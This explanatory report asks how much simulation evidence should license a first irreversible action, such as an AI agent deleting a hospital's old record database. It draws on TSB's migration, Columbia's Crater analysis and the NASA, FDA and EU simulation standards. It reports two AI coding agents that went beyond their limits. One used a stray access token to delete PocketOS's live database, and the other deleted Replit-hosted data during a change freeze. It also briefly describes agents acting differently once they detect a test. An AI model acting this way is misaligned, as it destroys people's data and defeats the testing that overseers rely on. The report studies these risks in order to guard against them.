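# How much simulation evidence should license a first irreversible real-world action

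## What does it mean to act for the first time on simulation evidence?

A simulation runs a model of a system to show how the system would behave. The simulator is the model together with the software that runs it. Engineers simulate cars, aircraft, spacecraft, robots and computer systems because a simulated failure costs little and hurts nobody, and they usually test the real thing before anyone depends on it. Sometimes they can't, as with the descent of a spacecraft built to land only once. Whoever approves an action like that has to rely largely on simulation. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves.

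Suppose a hospital is replacing its patient-record system. An AI agent would copy every record into the new system, convert it to the new format, check the result and then delete the old database. It couldn't try again after the deletion, because there would be nothing left to copy from. The hospital's engineers have built a mock-up of both systems, filled it with invented patients and had the agent do the whole job there a thousand times, and their checks found no errors. Should the hospital now let the agent move the real records?

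The hospital is imaginary, but the pressure to switch record systems is real. *Examining Electronic Medical Record Migration in a Team-Based Primary Care Clinic* (Moloney and Sundareswaran, 2026) followed 11 family physicians in Ontario through such a switch. They wanted to leave their old supplier because its prices had doubled, according to one participant, and support for their server was ending.

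The mock-up counts as a simulation only under a fairly loose definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that works step by step through an approximate solution of a mathematical model, as a weather forecast does. The hospital's engineers have built one system to mimic another without solving any equations, which is enough under a broader definition in the same article. Unusually, the agent in the mock-up is the real agent, and only the hospital around it is an imitation. The philosopher Eric Winsberg's warning that simulation results "are not automatically reliable", which the encyclopedia quotes, applies whichever definition is used.

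### Degrees of irreversibility

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects in time or at acceptable cost. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree, and people who classify AI agents' actions treat it that way. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that someone can compensate for, and those that are irreversible. The last class includes actions that someone could compensate for only at prohibitive expense. One of the paper's examples is deleting unique data without a backup, which is the hospital's final step. The paper also argues that only different tools or a different order of work would help here, not a cleverer agent, because no amount of planning can unsend a delivered email.

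*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five levels and attaches a permission to each. The hospital steps in this table are illustrations added for this report.

| Level | What recovery takes | A hospital step of this kind | Suggested permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, since nothing outside changes | Reading the old records | Act alone |
| R1 | Putting back a saved earlier state | Writing a converted record that nobody has opened yet | Act, then notify |
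| R2 | A further action with a known, limited cost | Cancelling a contract that the supplier will reinstate for a fixed fee | Ask, or keep to an agreed budget |
| R3 | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Changing who can log in | Ask every time |
| R4 | No recovery is possible | Deleting the only copy of the old database | Never on the agent's own authority |

A backup moves the deletion from R4 to R1 only under the three conditions that Waghmare and Sufi set for exact restoration: the saved state is complete, the agent can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outside party has seen the changed state or acted on it. The third condition is the hardest to meet in a hospital. If a nurse gives a drug because the new system has lost the record of a patient's allergy, restoring the database does not help the patient.

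Backups also go out of date. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a whole saved file erased someone else's later edits in all eight cases where such edits existed. If the hospital copies its records on Sunday night, restoring that copy on Monday morning would lose almost nothing, but by Thursday it would erase three days of prescriptions and notes. The switch to the new system therefore starts becoming irreversible when staff begin working in it, possibly well before the agent deletes anything.

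Something close to this happened to TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, when it moved from its former owner's computer platform to a new one in April 2018, mostly in a single event. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), which explains why the regulator fined the bank, describes the move as irreversible. The data arrived safely, but the new platform then failed. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2022), the problems lasted until December, fraudsters exploited the confusion, and TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress. The money did not restore the months customers had lost, and they had no say in the decision to migrate.

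Even when an action causes harm, people may not know how reversible it is. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database. Railway, the cloud provider that held the data, later explained that a deletion ordered through its programming interface took effect immediately, with no undo option, while the same deletion ordered through its web dashboard could be reversed for 48 hours. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway first said it could not recover the data or any backups. It recovered the data two days later. In the meantime, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup, and its customers reconstructed their bookings from payment histories and calendars. Much of the harm fell on these customers, who had not hired the agent.

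Most agents have few mechanisms for undoing anything. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on memory and governance in AI agents, found some form of rollback in only 27. That count includes both correcting an agent's own stored facts, which does not restore a deleted database, and the much rarer ability to reverse a payment or a deletion.

### How new is a first action?

An action counts as a first if the same system has never taken it for real in the same conditions, even if it has done so a thousand times in a mock-up. Deciding whether systems and conditions are the same takes judgement, because no two cases match in every respect.

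Whether TSB's migration to a new banking platform counted as a first depends on how it is described. TSB's new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, had a history of buying banks in Spain and moving them onto its own platform, Proteo. To Sabadell, this was one more migration. The Prudential Regulation Authority saw an unproven version of Proteo, heavily customised for Britain, running in new data centres under a contractor that had never managed British suppliers. No major British bank had attempted a migration on that scale before. The regulator's description seems better, and not only with hindsight, because the service depended on the things that differed from Spain.

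For the hospital, the obvious set of similar past cases (its reference class) is other hospitals' record migrations. There are many of these, but they are more limited evidence than one would hope, partly because people carried them out rather than an AI agent. Miake-Lye, Cogan and colleagues (2023), in *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, found 40 publications on such transitions, eight of which dealt with moving the data. One of the eight reported that no two sites had moved their data in the same way. Sittig, Yackel and Singh (2023), in *Five Strategies for a Safer EHR Modernization Journey*, warn that large transitions carry greater risks to patients, so the Ontario clinic, with some 13,000 patients, is weak evidence about a big hospital.

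Another possible reference class is AI agents that work with live databases. It would include the PocketOS case and one from July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on all changes. Both cases are alarming, but neither can be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has counted how often agents handled live databases properly. Also, nobody had told those agents to delete anything, whereas the hospital's agent will be ordered to. The hospital's plan looks fairly routine or close to unprecedented, depending on which class one picks.

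### Verification and validation

When an action has few real precedents, the decision to take it has to rest in large part on the simulation. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) distinguishes verification, which checks whether a simulator complies with its own specification, from validation, which checks how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use.

Suppose the specification limits the mock database's allergy field to 200 characters, and verification confirms that limit. If the real database allows 2,000, the simulator passes verification but fails validation, and the agent has never handled an allergy note longer than 200 characters.

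TSB had both kinds of failure at once. Its new platform ran on two data centres in parallel, so that either could take over from the other. A few weeks before the move, TSB's technical staff agreed to test only one, which would have been reasonable if the two had been alike. TSB's board later said, in a statement reported by IT Europa, that the specification required identical centres but their configurations differed in certain areas. This mismatch between the real system and its specification was a failure of verification, though in the platform and not in a simulator. There was also a failure of validation, because the test environment did not match the real system. After the launch, errors in how the two centres worked together broke customers' sessions on the website and the mobile app.

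Validation is always for an intended use, the particular question or decision for which someone will rely on the results, so calling a simulator "validated" is incomplete without naming that use. The hospital's mock-up, for example, may predict very well how many hours the transfer will take without showing whether drug doses will remain correct after the conversion.

A simulator's domain of validation is the range of conditions in which engineers have compared it with real data and found that the two agree. If the hospital's engineers checked their mock-up against records from 2012 onwards, a chart transferred from an even older system in 1998 lies outside that domain. The simulator will still process an imitation of that chart, and the output may look no different. NASA's standard allows such extrapolation but distinguishes it from use within the validated range, which is partly why NASA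 grades simulators on credibility scales.

A simulation of a first action is harder to validate because the full job has never been done, so there is no real result to compare it with. The standard accepts a similar system or a more detailed simulator as the point of comparison, but then its similarity to the real job is also in question. For parts of the job, the hospital can make a real comparison by having the agent move 500 real records while the old system stays in place, and asking clinicians to read the results. It can't make such a comparison for the deletion.

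### Three reasons a simulated success may not carry over

One reason an agent might succeed a thousand times in the mock-up and then fail in the hospital is that the simulator misrepresents the world. PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system set aside for testing, when it found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to reach live data. In a mock-up without that token, the agent would have appeared harmless. In a medical case, the US Department of Veterans Affairs inspector general's report *New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* found that a new record system had sent orders for care to a queue that staff did not know existed. According to MeriTalk's summary of the review, more than 11,000 orders went undelivered between October 2020 and June 2021, and there were 149 adverse events for patients, two of them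 major. A simulator based on the staff's understanding of the system would have left the queue out.

The simulator may also be accurate while the tests miss the case that occurs. For example, medical records say when a patient should come back for the next colonoscopy. *Design and implementation of an end-to-end AI-driven colonoscopy recall workflow at scale*, a 2026 article, reports that these intervals rarely migrate intact, so institutions fall back on a generic interval, and clinicians assume that the field is correct. An accurate simulator would reproduce this fault on every run, but the agent would still pass a thousand runs out of a thousand if the engineers' check only counted records and confirmed that no field was empty. One of the people Moloney and Sundareswaran interviewed worried more about inaccurate data than about missing data, because a blank prompts someone to ask.

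The remaining possibility is that the tested system behaves differently when its actions are real. Even if the mock-up matches the world in every respect that matters to the records, the agent may act differently because it can tell the two apart. Invented patients with tidy histories, for example, could reveal that the setting is a test. Researchers call an AI model's ability to tell that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". Older engineering fields offer little guidance on this problem because the things they test, such as aircraft wings, can't detect a test.

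These problems have different remedies. Another nine thousand runs in the same mock-up may turn up a case that the tests had missed, provided that the runs vary and the checks look at the right fields. But they will never reveal an unknown queue that the mock-up lacks. Someone has to compare the simulator with the real hospital to find that. Even a perfect simulator with exhaustive tests would not show whether the agent acts the same way when the patients are real.

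### What the decision-maker can do

Besides proceeding or refusing, the hospital's managers can rehearse a reversible part of the job, limit the damage a failure could do, or gather more evidence.

Experienced organisations seem to rehearse when they can. In a comment on TSB quoted by Computer Weekly, IBM described how another bank moved to a new platform. The team ran several trial migrations, rolled each one back and fixed what had gone wrong, then opened the platform to staff and small groups of customers before everyone else. The Ontario clinic made its old system read-only and kept it available while the data was moved in stages. Staff called this period the "gray zone" and found it one of the hardest parts of the move, because they had to look things up in two places and check records by hand. The equivalent at the hospital is to let the agent do everything except the deletion. Even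 this calls for some care, because the PocketOS agent did its damage from a test environment.

Limiting the damage means accepting that the agent may fail and making the failure less harmful. Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours before it becomes final, which would have spared PocketOS its two days. The same delay would help a hospital much less, because errors there surface slowly. The undelivered orders at Veterans Affairs piled up for eight months before the clinical review, and a wrong colonoscopy date may do no harm for years. A delay protects only against mistakes that someone notices before it runs out. An offline copy that the agent cannot reach, kept for several years, suits a hospital better, though it costs money and creates another set of private records to guard.

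More evidence could come from a better mock-up, supervised transfers of real records, or other hospitals. Gathering it takes time, and the value of waiting depends on how much the hospital could still learn and change. Refusing to let the agent act also has drawbacks. The old server will still lose its support, and if people do the migration instead, they will make mistakes too. VA OIG (2024) lists "deficiencies with the migration of patient information" among the problems with the Veterans Affairs system.

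A licence to act usually comes with conditions on what the agent may do, on which system, after which checks, and who can stop it. Waghmare and Sufi build one such condition into their scheme. If an action is treated as restorable because of a saved copy, the agent must have confirmation that the copy exists before acting; otherwise the action returns to its stricter level. The hospital might require a successful test restoration from the offline copy and a clinician's signature on a sample of converted records. It might also require the same version of the agent that ran in the mock-up, so the permission would lapse if the supplier updated the model the week before.

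Conditions of this kind work only if someone can still stop the action when the evidence arrives. TSB's managers made five formal decisions in April 2018. The first, on the 10th, committed the bank to migrating off the old platform. The final report on the platform's performance tests came on the 17th, and the next day the board considered a 972-page memo on whether the bank was ready. The test report noted that the tests of the digital services had not covered both data centres working together, but the memo that summarised the tests did not flag this.

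## How is a simulator shown to be trustworthy?

TSB's board went ahead after reading a memo that did not mention a gap in the tests. In January 2003, the managers of the space shuttle *Columbia*'s flight also relied on an analysis whose limits nobody had fully explained to them, and the shuttle's seven astronauts died on the way home.

### Crater and the loss of Columbia

About 81 seconds after launch, a block of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, analysts at Boeing, one of the contractors, estimated the damage with Crater. This was a formula for how deep a piece of debris digs into the tiles that protect the shuttle from the heat of re-entry:

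p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the pit, and L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is the debris's speed perpendicular to the surface, and V* is the speed it needs to break the tile's coating. S and T are the tile's strength and density.

Engineers had checked Crater against tests with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, because they did not believe anything larger could hit the shuttle. The foam measured about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as much. Its density, speed and length-to-diameter ratio were within Crater's limits, but its diameter was about 6 inches and the limit was 2. At the same speed and density, the formula predicts that a cylinder 6 inches across and 20 inches long makes a pit about eleven times deeper than a test cylinder 3/8 of an inch across and 3 inches long, but nobody had checked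 whether real tiles behave that way.

Alarmingly, Crater predicted a pit deeper than the tile was thick. The engineers discounted this result for two reasons. The formula ignored the tile's dense bottom layer, which is stronger than the rest, and it had predicted more damage than occurred in earlier tests, so they regarded it as conservative. The second reason was weaker, because Crater had been shown to overestimate damage only for the small test pieces, and the foam was far outside that range.

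The team had a similar formula for the wing's reinforced carbon leading edge, based on tests with ice. It predicted a hole at impact angles above 15 degrees. In the one scenario where the foam hit the leading edge, the angle was 21 degrees, but the engineers judged that the edge would hold because foam is lighter than ice. The foam had in fact hit the leading edge, and on 1 February hot gas entered the wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke up.

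Military images of the wing in orbit might have provided better evidence. Engineers wanted them, and a NASA manager initiated a request, but the agency withdrew it within 90 minutes. Managers wanted proof of a "mandatory" need for the images, which the engineers could hardly provide without having the images. The person who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it here. The managers were never fully informed of the team's assumptions and uncertainties. The accident board later found that NASA's tools for evaluating debris damage, including Crater, were inadequate, according to findings published by Spaceflight Now.

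Running a simulator outside its domain of validation is sometimes justified. With a damaged shuttle already in orbit, a rough estimate was better than none. An alarming estimate from an unproven tool was a good reason to inspect the wing, and the engineers' reassurances were based on even less testing than the estimate was.

NASA wrote its simulation standard in response to a 2004 review of how the accident's lessons applied across the agency. An interim version appeared in 2006 and the first full one in 2008. The current edition, from March 2024, has 43 requirements, and some seem to have been written in direct response to Crater. For example, anyone who reports simulation results to a decision-maker must include an estimate of their uncertainty or say that none exists. They must also report the qualifications of the people who ran the simulator.

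### How much rests on the simulation?

The first step in the standard is to assess how critical the simulation is. This depends on how bad a wrong decision would be and on simulation influence, meaning how much of the decision rests on simulation rather than other evidence. NASA suggests five levels for each and combines them in a matrix, which projects may adapt.

| Simulation influence | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
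|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| 4: Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 3: Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| 2: Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1: Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

Red cells are "clear candidates" for meeting every requirement in the standard. In yellow cells, project managers decide together with NASA's technical authority, the official who checks their engineering judgement. In green cells, there is no pressing need to meet the requirements. A consequence is catastrophic if it includes death, permanent disability or the total loss of the equipment. The hospital's deletion would belong in the catastrophic column, because a lost allergy record can kill someone.

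The influence level depends on what other evidence the decision-maker has. Most levels can be reached in two ways:

| Influence | Data on the real system in real conditions | Data on similar systems in similar conditions | Credible results from another simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Controlling | None | None | None |
| 4: Significant | None | Ample | None |
| 4: Significant | None | None | Yes |
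| 3: Moderate | Limited | Ample | None |
| 3: Moderate | None | Ample | Yes |
| 2: Minor | Some | Makes no difference | None |
| 2: Minor | Limited | Some | Yes |
| 1: Negligible | Ample | Makes no difference | None |
| 1: Negligible | Some | Available | Yes |

Before a first action, there is no data on the real system in real conditions, so only the rows that begin with "None" apply. If the simulation is the only evidence, its influence is controlling. Ample data from similar systems reduces its influence to significant, and adding a credible second simulator reduces it to moderate. It can't go lower until someone has tried at least part of the action in the real world.

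How much this helps depends on the stakes. If the worst outcome is a severe injury, which NASA classes as significant, moving from level 4 to level 3 changes the decision from red to yellow. If the worst outcome is a death, all three levels are red, so a potentially catastrophic first action remains a candidate for the full set of requirements however many similar cases the decision-maker collects.

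Two features of the influence table seem questionable. It has no row for a decision backed by only a handful of similar cases, since level 5 is for decisions with none and level 4 is for those with plenty. The hospital is roughly in between, because it can learn from many past migrations but few involved an AI agent. In the table, a second simulator also counts for about as much as ample data from similar systems, since either is enough to move a decision out of level 5. That gives the second simulator too much credit if it shares a mistake with the first, as any two mock-ups based on what the Veterans Affairs staff knew would have left out the same queue.

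The hospital can split the job and move the 500 real records first, which would give the managers limited real data about the transfer. That data, together with some evidence from other hospitals and a second credible simulator, would reduce the simulation's influence on the decision to minor, and the transfer would be rated yellow. The deletion would stay red and need its own assessment.

### What would validate the simulator?

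Criticality determines how much care should go into the simulator. NASA scores the care it has received from 0 to 4 on each of several factors, including validation. The hospital examples here are illustrations and do not come from NASA.

| Validation level | What NASA requires | What it might mean at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Nobody has checked the mock-up against anything |
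| 1 | A sound concept for a clearly stated use | Experts agree that the design covers the right systems |
| 2 | Agreement with a similar system on at least some important results | The mock-up reproduces another hospital's migration |
| 3 | Agreement with the real system in a representative environment, on all important results and over much of its range | The mock-up reproduces a rehearsal on full copies of the hospital's own systems |
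| 4 | Agreement with the real system in its operating environment, on all results and over its full range | The mock-up reproduces the real migration, including the deletion |

From level 2 upwards, a more detailed simulator can replace real measurements, but only if it has reached the same level. Level 4 therefore always ultimately depends on data from the real system in operation. Such data normally don't exist before a first action, so the simulator can usually reach level 3 at most.

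NASA's (2026) handbook for the standard has an example that does reach level 4. Engineers modeled how much power the International Space Station's solar panels would produce when parts of the station cast shadows on them. The model simplified the station's shape and much of the reflected light. Its predictions agreed well with telemetry and video from the station, which was already in orbit. The handbook also allows engineers to extend a simulator's domain of validation when a prediction outside that domain proves correct, so the first real action may provide the validation that the second one relies on.

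Validation is one of eleven factors that NASA grades in this way. Five concern how people built the simulator, such as its verification and the source of its data, and six concern how they used it, such as whether they know which inputs change the results most. NASA advises against combining the scores, which seems right because perfect verification would not have made up for Crater's lack of tests with large debris. One factor compares the proposed use with earlier uses of the same simulator. A simulator that nobody has used before, such as the hospital's purpose-built mock-up, can score no more than 1 on it.

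When engineers do go beyond the domain of validation, they must attach a warning to the results that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this could affect the results. In Crater's case, managers would have learned from the warning that the foam was 400 times the volume of the largest test piece. It is less clear whether they would have acted on it, since some had decided that the strike was harmless before the analysis began.

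NASA's standard sets no minimum score. Each project must set its own thresholds and report where it has missed them, but NASA does not forbid anyone to act on a simulator that scores 1. This is understandable, since the standard covers every kind of simulation the agency uses, but it means that managers can use the standard to judge how good their evidence is and not how good it needs to be. NASA's handbook usefully adds that engineers should set the criteria for a good match before they compare the simulator with reality, because otherwise the results, or a shortage of money, may influence what they accept.

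### When the simulator contains AI

The 2026 edition of the handbook is the first to include guidance on AI models. The guidance covers models that predict how a real system will respond, such as a neural network trained to imitate a slower physics simulator. People should assess such a model much as they would any other statistical model, using validation data not used in its training.

NASA suggests several things to look for:

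- enough training data to fit every parameter of the model with the confidence that the use requires
- data from abnormal conditions as well as normal ones
- checks for patterns in the data that are only coincidences
- checks for training data that is "too clean", which would leave the model unable to cope with the noise in real inputs

Outsiders often can't check any of this. Even when a developer publishes an AI model's parameters, the training data usually stays private, and according to the handbook this may make evaluation difficult or impossible.

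All of this guidance concerns AI inside the simulator. It would be relevant if the hospital used one language model to invent the patients and another to play the nurses who look up their records, and the point about clean data would matter most. The guidance does not cover the migration agent, because the agent is being tested and is not part of the simulator.

### The same idea in medicine

Medical device makers have a similar scheme in V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). According to NASA's handbook, it adapts several concepts from NASA's standard. The user states the question that the simulation should help answer and the "context of use", which is close to what NASA calls the intended use. The user then rates the model's risk from its influence on the decision and the consequence of being wrong, and sets verification and validation goals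 to match.

Blood pumps, for example, can damage blood cells, and engineers can simulate the damage. In a 2019 article on applying V&V 40 to such pumps, Morrison, Hariharan and colleagues considered the same simulation for a pump that supports a patient for a few hours during heart surgery and for one that assists a failing heart for longer. The second use needed stronger evidence. V&V 40 also has the user judge how relevant the validation tests are to the context of use. Crater would have done badly on relevance, because its tests were sound but used much smaller debris.

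The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises V&V 40. Its guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), recommends a "risk-informed framework" for companies that submit simulation evidence. Mezher (2022), in *Computational modeling and simulation*, reported that the draft had nine steps and drew heavily on V&V 40. The guidance is for models based on physics or known mechanisms. It does not cover standalone AI models (MedTech Intelligence, *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*).

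In January 2025, the FDA published a separate draft for AI models that support decisions about drugs, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *FDA issues detailed guidance for biopharma industry*, describes the draft's risk matrix as having the same two axes as NASA's: how much the AI model contributes relative to other evidence, and how serious a wrong decision would be. The draft's seventh and last step is to decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use. European rules on the credibility of driving simulators follow a broadly similar logic. Since the fields agree this much, the basic questions are probably the right ones, although the schemes are not independent of each other.

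### A simulator that replaced animal trials

In at least one case, a regulator has let simulation replace animal trials. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin and have to supply it themselves, but too much can cause a seizure or death. In the 2000s several groups were developing automated systems in which a sensor measures glucose, an algorithm calculates the insulin dose and a pump delivers it. They would normally have had to test a new algorithm on animals before trying it on people. In January 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for those trials.

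The UVA/Padova simulator contains 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each has different values for traits such as how fast the gut absorbs sugar and how strongly the body responds to insulin. The simulator also imitates the errors of a glucose sensor and the limits of a pump. A developer connects an algorithm to it, feeds the virtual patients meals and tracks their glucose.

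One reason this was acceptable is that the simulator was built on human data. Its core model came from experiments in which researchers gave 204 people without diabetes a meal containing chemical tracers and followed the sugar through their bodies. The developers then adapted the model to type 1 diabetes and compared it with clinical data from people with the disease. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes comparisons with glucose records from children in clinical trials and from adults in whom doctors had induced moderately low glucose.

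The simulator also only had to be as informative as an animal trial, which is much easier than predicting exactly what would happen to a particular person. Animal trials are fairly weak evidence because they use few animals, whose metabolism differs from a person's, and they give little idea of how an algorithm would cope with the variety of human patients.

The most important reason, for anyone considering a first irreversible action, is that passing the simulator qualified an algorithm for a small human study in a hospital, where staff watched the patients and could switch off the pump. Nobody can remove insulin from the body, but a nurse can counteract it with glucose. Kovatchev and colleagues wrote that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in people, and that simulation can rule out bad algorithms but can't replace clinical trials.

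The simulator had faults, too. Its developers later revised how it modeled low glucose, the most dangerous condition for these patients, and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Human studies followed the simulated ones, so patients did not depend on the first version being right about everything.

The precedent would be a good argument for letting the hospital's agent move a few hundred real records under supervision after it had passed in the mock-up, but a poor one for letting it delete the old database. A nurse can treat low blood sugar with glucose, but no one would be standing by with a way to reverse a mistaken deletion.

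### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

Some philosophers and scientists think that the word "validated" is too strong. The best-known statement of this view is a 1994 article in *Science* by Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz, *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. They argued that verifying or validating a numerical model of a natural system is impossible. They used "verify" to mean proving a model true, which is much more than checking a simulator against its specification.

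Their argument starts from the fact that natural systems are open. A model of groundwater, for example, needs values for the unmeasured rock between boreholes, and influences that the model leaves out can always affect the real system. If the model's predictions match the observations, it is a logical fallacy to conclude that the model is true, because a different model might have matched them equally well, or two errors might have cancelled out. Agreement with data can confirm a model to some degree, but never completely. This mattered because governments wanted to use such models to decide whether buried nuclear waste would stay put for thousands of years.

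Crater is a good example of this. Many formulas could have matched the tests with small debris and still given very different predictions for a block 400 times larger, and the tests could not show which formula was right.

The usual reply is that a model doesn't have to be true, only good enough for the job. The philosopher Wendy Parker develops this into an adequacy-for-purpose view, most fully in *Model Evaluation* (2020). A map of the London Underground gets distances and directions wrong, but it is adequate for changing trains. On Parker's view, adequacy depends on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as on how well the model matches its target. In the *Columbia* case, the user and the circumstances mattered as well as the size of the debris. Crater may have been adequate for an experienced analyst checking small pieces of ice on launch day, but it was inadequate for a newcomer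 assessing a large block of foam for managers who would not see the caveats.

NASA defines validation in terms of how accurate a model is for its intended uses, so accuracy is a matter of degree. This is most of what Oreskes and her co-authors wanted.

The reply works best where people can check adequacy directly, as the developers of the diabetes simulator could, since human studies soon followed. A first irreversible action has no precedent, so the claim that a simulator is adequate for predicting it depends on an argument that the new case resembles the old ones closely enough. Oreskes's objection still applies there in a narrower form. Statistical methods can bound the sim-to-real gap, but they too require some reason to think that the cases already compared are like the new one.

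In physical engineering, that reason often comes from well-understood physics. NASA's handbook advises that a model's physics and the size of its errors matter more outside the domain of validation. Many physical quantities also change gradually, so a small step outside the domain usually carries little risk. This is less true of software, where an allergy note one character too long for its field may lose its ending.

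## What do car regulators accept from simulation?

Engineers understand the physics of an automated car's brakes and tyres well, but its software may brake for a manhole lid or fail to notice a cyclist. Nobody could drive enough test miles to show from road data alone that such a car is as safe as a human driver, and some necessary tests would endanger people, so manufacturers simulate the rare and dangerous situations. In the European Union (EU), a public authority judges the simulation evidence before the car goes on sale, while in the United States the manufacturer judges it.

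### The tests Europe insists on seeing

The main EU law on driverless vehicles is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area, drive a fixed route between two hubs, or park themselves. Each design needs type approval, a decision by a national authority that covers every vehicle of that type. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", which the law defines as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable situations.

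Manufacturers can use simulation, a test track and public roads to show this, but the approval tests "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, and a separate clause stops manufacturers from replacing them with simulated ones. These are some of them:

| Test | What the vehicle has to deal with |
|---|---|
| Lane keeping | At least five minutes of driving, with a swerving vehicle ahead and another close alongside |
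| Pedestrian | A dummy crossing at 5 km/h, sometimes with a ball or shopping bag in the scene |
| Cyclist | A dummy crossing at 15 km/h, and one going straight on as the vehicle turns right across its path |
| Hard braking ahead | A lead vehicle that slows by at least 6 m/s² until it stops |
| Hidden obstacle | A lead vehicle that swerves away to reveal a stationary car, motorcycle or pedestrian |
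| Harmless object | A manhole lid or small branch, for which the vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² |

A test applies only if the situation it covers falls within the vehicle's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it was built for. The authority chooses the exact combinations of speed, position and road curvature, so a manufacturer can't tune the vehicle to pass one known version of each test.

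The physical tests are partly imitations too, since they use soft targets as pedestrians and cyclists, and engineers may trigger faults artificially. But the car, its sensors and its brakes are real. The weakness of these tests is that there are so few. The manufacturer must still satisfy the authority that the vehicle stays under control in untested conditions that could occur on the road. Simulation is likely to matter most here, and the law lets manufacturers use it in particular for situations that are difficult to test on a track or a road.

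The hospital could copy this arrangement for its record migration. Even if the agent had done well in the mock-up, managers would pick some of the most awkward real records, such as the longest allergy notes and the oldest charts, and watch the agent convert them, but they could not test the irreversible deletion this way.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the law in March 2026. It keeps the ban on simulation-only approval and the rules on simulators, and adds requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and later returns to its user. Until now, the EU has approved driverless vehicles under a scheme that allows at most 1,500 registrations of each type per year. The Commission considers it appropriate to lift this limit, starting with valet parking.

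Valet parking is a sensible place to start because the car may not exceed 30 km/h and can usually handle a problem by stopping. It must avoid every collision with people or obstacles that cross its path. Its tests include placing the smallest road user it is meant to detect behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp, and disconnecting a sensor while the car is moving.

### How Europe assesses a driving simulator

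A manufacturer that wants to use simulation results must first show that its simulator is credible. Part 4 of the law's third annex sets out the assessment, which looks at five properties:

- capability: what the simulator can do, and what risks come with using it
- accuracy: how well it reproduces real data
- correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability: how much training and experience its users need
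- fitness for purpose: how well it suits this driving system and the conditions the system is built for

The first decision is how thorough the assessment should be. As in NASA's scheme, this depends on what could happen to people and on how much the simulation influences the result. Some simulators are "clear candidates" for a full assessment, the assessor has discretion over others, and the rest don't need one. These three outcomes also match NASA's red, yellow and green.

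For a full assessment, the manufacturer must document where its data came from (the "data pedigree"). It must also show that the validation data cover the functions the simulator is meant to imitate, and explain how engineers adjusted the model to fit the measurements. Finally, it must keep every version of the simulator that produced evidence for the approval, so that anyone can trace a result to the version that produced it.

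The next step is verification, in which engineers look for mistakes in the code, estimate the errors that rounding and approximation introduce, and search for combinations of inputs that make the simulator behave unrealistically. They also run a sensitivity analysis, changing inputs and settings individually or in combination to see which affect the results most. For example, if a slight change in the assumed grip of the tyres turns a near miss into a crash, the engineers need to know that grip precisely.

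To validate a simulator, the manufacturer compares it with the real world. It could compare how often a sensor detects an object, how the car's speed changes over time, or when the car begins to brake. Engineers can test the camera, road and vehicle models separately or together. Testing them together seems important, because small errors in each model could add up. The manufacturer then estimates how uncertain the simulator's results are and adds a safety margin where necessary.

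The outcome is an envelope, the law's term for the conditions in which the manufacturer may use the simulator as evidence. It is close to a domain of validation, and it can be narrower than the conditions the car is designed for. For example, a simulator might be credible for dry motorways but not for snow, when the car is meant to drive on both. The manufacturer would then need other evidence for snow, or would have to give up selling a car that drives in it.

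The law also requires, more ambitiously, that the validation scenarios be sufficient for the simulator to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". Taken literally, this is impossible to show because, as Oreskes and her co-authors argued, a model can match every comparison made so far and still be wrong about the next one. A more reasonable interpretation is that the scenarios should be varied enough for any new one to resemble some of them. Even on that reading, the requirement fits awkwardly with the idea of an envelope.

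### Who decides how close is close enough?

The law doesn't specify how closely simulated and real results must agree. The manufacturer chooses a tolerance and has to justify it for the purpose of the test.

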